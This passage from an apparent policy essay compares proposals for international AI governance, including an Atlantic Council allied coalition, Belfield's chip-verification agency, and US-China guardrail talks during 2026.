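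That last promise matters most to the allies who lost access in June, but it is the least detailed. The commission does not say what would justify a cut-off, how much notice members would get, or what they could do if Washington broke the promise.

The proposal reflects lessons from the 2025 chip tiers. It would still sort countries into core allies, emerging partners, unaligned countries and adversaries, but with clear standards for moving up and a warning against excluding existing allies. Poland would have had less reason to object to such a system, though some countries would still be in the lowest tier.

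Thirteen of the 19 commissioners worked for technology companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, and none represented an allied government. Atlantic Council staff and contributors wrote the text, and the council says donors do not control its conclusions. Still, the plan would be more convincing if allies had helped to draft it, since it proposes writing AI standards jointly with them.

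### Institutions modelled on nuclear agreements

The fullest account of how to check commitments comes from Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes four institutions that build on one another:

1. **Domestic regulation.** A company would notify its government before training a model with more than about 10^26 computing operations, and might later need approval. It would protect the weights from theft, and independent testers would examine the model before release.
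2. **An International AI Agency.** Like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), it would monitor whether countries keep to common safeguards, while also promoting research and sharing the benefits.
3. **A Secure Chips Agreement.** Like the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), it would make access depend on safeguards. A country could not import the most advanced chips unless the agency had certified its regulation.
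4. **An allied public-private partnership.** The United States, its allies and companies would train frontier models together at secure sites, starting with a pilot project.

Chips are both the reward and the means of checking compliance. Each advanced chip would have an identity number in a registry, and auditors would trace the chip from the factory to the data centre. They could then send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip busy with an undeclared training run might fail to respond in time. The auditors would learn whether the chip was in use, but not what it was computing.

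Such checks can work without testing every chip. If a share *f* of the chips in a data centre is secretly training a model, and auditors test *n* of the data centre's chips at random, their chance of catching at least one is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*. If 1,000 of 100,000 chips are being used this way (*f* = 1 per cent), testing 100 chips would expose the violation 63 per cent of the time, and testing 300 would expose it 95 per cent of the time. The calculation assumes that every chip is in the registry, but smuggled chips would not be.

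Belfield thinks AI suits this kind of control because few companies can make the necessary equipment. Many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three suppliers, compared with 6 to 59 for the goods that nuclear exporters control.

The design depends on frontier models continuing to need enormous numbers of chips. Belfield accepts that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, would weaken the case for it. Chinese developers are only months behind despite their shortage of chips, which is some evidence that this problem already exists. A finished model is also much easier to copy than enriched uranium, so control over chips does little once somebody has published the weights.

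### Bargaining directly with China

Some Democrats in Congress would begin with China, the main rival, instead. On 23 September 2026, the day before Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping in Washington, Senator Maria Cantwell and 16 colleagues asked Trump to negotiate a formal agreement on frontier AI. In their letter, quoted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*, they called for standards for developing and testing models, human control over autonomous systems, and technological verification. They wanted cooperation with many countries but said it "must start" with China.

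| Proposal | Members | What they would give up | What they would gain | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company heads, as reported by PYMNTS | US and allies, without China | Not stated | Access to models, trade in chips | Not stated |
| Atlantic Council commission | US, allies and partners | Sole control of their standards, some freedom to export | Shared technology, test results, assurances of supply | Technical controls and audits |
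| Belfield's agency and chip agreement | Countries with certified regulation | Freedom to train frontier models unmonitored | Advanced chips, shared benefits | Chip registry, usage reports, inspections |
| Belfield's joint project | US, allies and companies | Eventually, separate frontier projects | A share in jointly trained models | Training at secure joint sites |
| Cantwell and colleagues | US and China first | Freedom to develop and test without agreed limits | Less danger from the other's models | Technological verification |

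American officials justify light regulation by pointing to China. The senators' route addresses that argument, but a coalition whose rules bind only Japan, Britain and the United States cannot. The Atlantic Council's commission compares its task to the NPT, which 59 states signed in 1968 under American leadership. But the Soviet Union helped draft that treaty, so it is a better precedent for the senators' route than for a coalition against China.

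The drawback for allies is that two rivals would write the rules. The senators expected the two countries' guardrails to "serve as a standard" for the whole world. If Washington agreed to them without consulting its allies, the deal would itself be a unilateral action.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

The results so far are modest. When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, neither side's official summary explicitly mentioned technology competition, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. In September the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, which the White House calls "super intelligence", and to set up a channel to warn each other about AI incidents. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).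 The US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, said there were "no specific new AI developments", according to Mills's *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (2026).

Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody explained what would count as an incident. By mid-November, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a speech that month that he also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

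Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). On the same day, Trump repeated his opposition to global AI regulation (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026), and the Commerce Department published its new limits on chips. Analysts told CNA that those limits would test the improved relationship (*Warm embrace, fragile truce*, 2026).

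The senators therefore got the conversation they asked for, but not the standards or the verification. Allies may find the military point especially awkward, because nine months earlier Washington had declined to endorse a similar principle with them in A Coruña. The administration seems to object less to the principle than to agreeing to it in a large group linked to the UN.

Verification would be the hardest part of any stronger deal. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a Chatham House paper by Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), argues that China cannot accept outsiders inspecting its companies' model weights and training, and that the United States has no incentive to let an international agreement constrain its industry. Checks on chips might be easier to accept because they reveal less.

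Washington could pursue both routes at the same time. It regularly consulted its NATO allies through a special group during the negotiations that led to the 1987 treaty with Moscow on intermediate-range missiles. A similar arrangement for AI would require few resources and would give allies a say before the two powers settled anything.

### Does a law at home bring influence abroad?

Those who want Congress to act, such as Kerry, generally assume that an AI law would make the United States a more credible leader. Its recent record supports only part of this, because the country led without such a law, though its partners could not count on its policy lasting. In 2024 it led the first UN resolution on AI and hosted the first meeting of the safety institutes, although Congress had not passed a general AI law. In September 2024 Belfield described regulation of frontier AI as American policy,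 but that policy rested largely on an executive order, which Trump revoked four months later.

Older examples suggest that unilateral action can either help or hurt international cooperation. The United States banned most aerosol sprays containing ozone-depleting chemicals in 1978, and in the 1980s it pushed other countries towards the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased those chemicals out. American manufacturers that already faced limits at home had a reason to want them everywhere. By contrast, after the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 stopped the United States from sharing nuclear secrets even with Britain, which had helped to develop the bomb, Britain built its own.

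The effect of a law depends on what it requires. A law requiring AI companies to test their models could reassure foreign buyers about safety, but it would not have prevented the June cut-off. A law requiring the government to give allies notice and a way to appeal would directly address the fear of being cut off. Neither would guarantee trust, as Pew's results for China suggest.

### Rules, access or independence

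After the June order, allied governments mostly asked for access rather than rules. Wilkinson and colleagues had already found in March that middle powers had become less interested in strict governance because they were anxious about access to frontier technology. A coalition that offered only common rules would give most members something they want less than a reliable supply.

Governments seek independence in AI partly as insurance against losing American supply, so a convincing guarantee of that supply should reduce their demand for independence. Some demand would remain, because governments have other reasons to build their own AI. The Atlantic Council commission judged that, as of early 2026, governments favouring local AI companies over American ones was "more a risk than a reality". That leaves time for a guarantee to have some effect, but it also suggests that the commercial damage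 had been small.

Members could share tests of AI models while keeping different laws. For example, they could agree on one test of how well a model can carry out cyberattacks. The EU could use the result to enforce its AI Act, the United States could use it in its voluntary review, and Japan could use it to decide what its ministries may buy. Common tests seem more achievable than common regulation, and they would spare companies from repeating work.

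### How a coalition could outlast an American government

A promise from one administration is worth little to a buyer who needs it to last longer than that administration. Suppose an ally is planning a data centre that will run for ten years, and expects a 70 per cent chance in each new presidential term that the US government will keep its promise. Any ten-year period includes two or three inaugurations, so the promise has a 49 or 34 per cent chance of surviving. If a law raised the figure for each term to 90 per cent, the chance of survival would be 81 or 73 per cent. These percentages are invented to illustrate why a modest gain in durability can matter a great deal to a long-term customer.

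A law or treaty is harder to reverse than an executive order, but it is not permanent. In 2019, Trump withdrew the United States from the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. An administration can also decline to enforce a rule, as the Commerce Department did with the Diffusion Rule for 18 months.

Another approach is to design the coalition so that it can continue without the United States. After Trump withdrew the United States from the Trans-Pacific Partnership trade agreement in 2017, the other 11 members suspended some of its provisions and put the rest into effect. The network of safety institutes has also continued, with Britain as coordinator. But an AI coalition would lose most of what it had to offer if it lost American chips and models, so this approach would do more to preserve common tests than access to that technology.

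Mutual dependence might better protect allies' access to American models. If American companies relied on Dutch chip-making machines, Korean memory and Japanese materials under the same agreement that supplied those countries with the models, a future president would have more to lose by cutting allies off. American companies already rely on all three, and that did not prevent the June order, probably because no ally threatened to hold anything back. Few allies would want to make that threat against the country that defends them.

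### Slow, exclusive and close to industry

Consensus among many governments takes years, but the Atlantic Council's commission counted about 18 new frontier models during its eight months of work, or roughly one every two weeks. If a coalition tried to agree on detailed rules for each kind of model, the rules would always be late. The coalition could move faster by starting with a few countries and delegating the design of tests to technical bodies, but countries left out at the start would have less say over the results.

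That would be hardest on developing countries. Many of them depend on the United States or China for technology and put access to computing power ahead of writing their own rules, according to Wilkinson and colleagues. Belfield's chip agreement could require a country to set up a certified system for regulating frontier training even if it wanted chips only to run existing models. The proposed agency would share benefits with its members, which might persuade some countries to accept the burden. If those benefits were small, China's organisation would look more attractive because it requires almost nothing of its members.

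The companies that know most about frontier models would also have a large part in writing the tests. Governments need their expertise, but a test that only a few large companies can afford to pass would protect those companies from smaller rivals. The largest labs attended the Évian lunch, and so did the heads of two smaller developers, France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere. Public testing institutes with their own staff and computers would be a stronger safeguard, but the American one currently has no permanent leader.

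### Whether agreement has to wait for a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues doubt that better proposals will be enough. They argue that the interests of the United States, China, the middle powers and the companies differ too much, and that rapid progress may become possible only when an AI disaster makes inaction too damaging. Their examples of past disasters include the Chernobyl accident of 1986, the financial crisis of 2008 and the global WannaCry ransomware attack of 2017.

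These examples were chosen partly because reform followed them, so they cannot show how often a crisis leads to agreement. The paper also covers the disjointed response to COVID-19, and concedes that crises produce governance "of some kind", which may be bad. The June cut-off was a small test of the theory. It put trusted-partner access on the G7's agenda, but access to the models was restored within weeks, apparently before anyone had agreed how to guarantee it in future.

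The paper recommends that governments draft treaties in advance, agree on which risks are unacceptable, and give their AI safety institutes authority to act in an emergency. Such preparation helped after Chernobyl. Within five months of the accident, governments had adopted a convention on notifying one another about nuclear accidents that could affect other countries. They could move that quickly because the IAEA already existed and had published guidelines on the subject the year before. The American and Chinese negotiators could do similar work now by deciding which AI incidents each side must report.

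Others think preparing for a crisis is not enough. Chesterman and Hall (2026), in *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, call for an international AI agency now, so that a few companies or powerful states do not decide the technology's future. Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) considered strengthening existing institutions more realistic, because competition between states makes deeper cooperation difficult. A coalition of allies could start with existing institutions by giving the safety institutes more money and a common set of tests. This would not require a disaster or China's consent, but the United States would have to take part.
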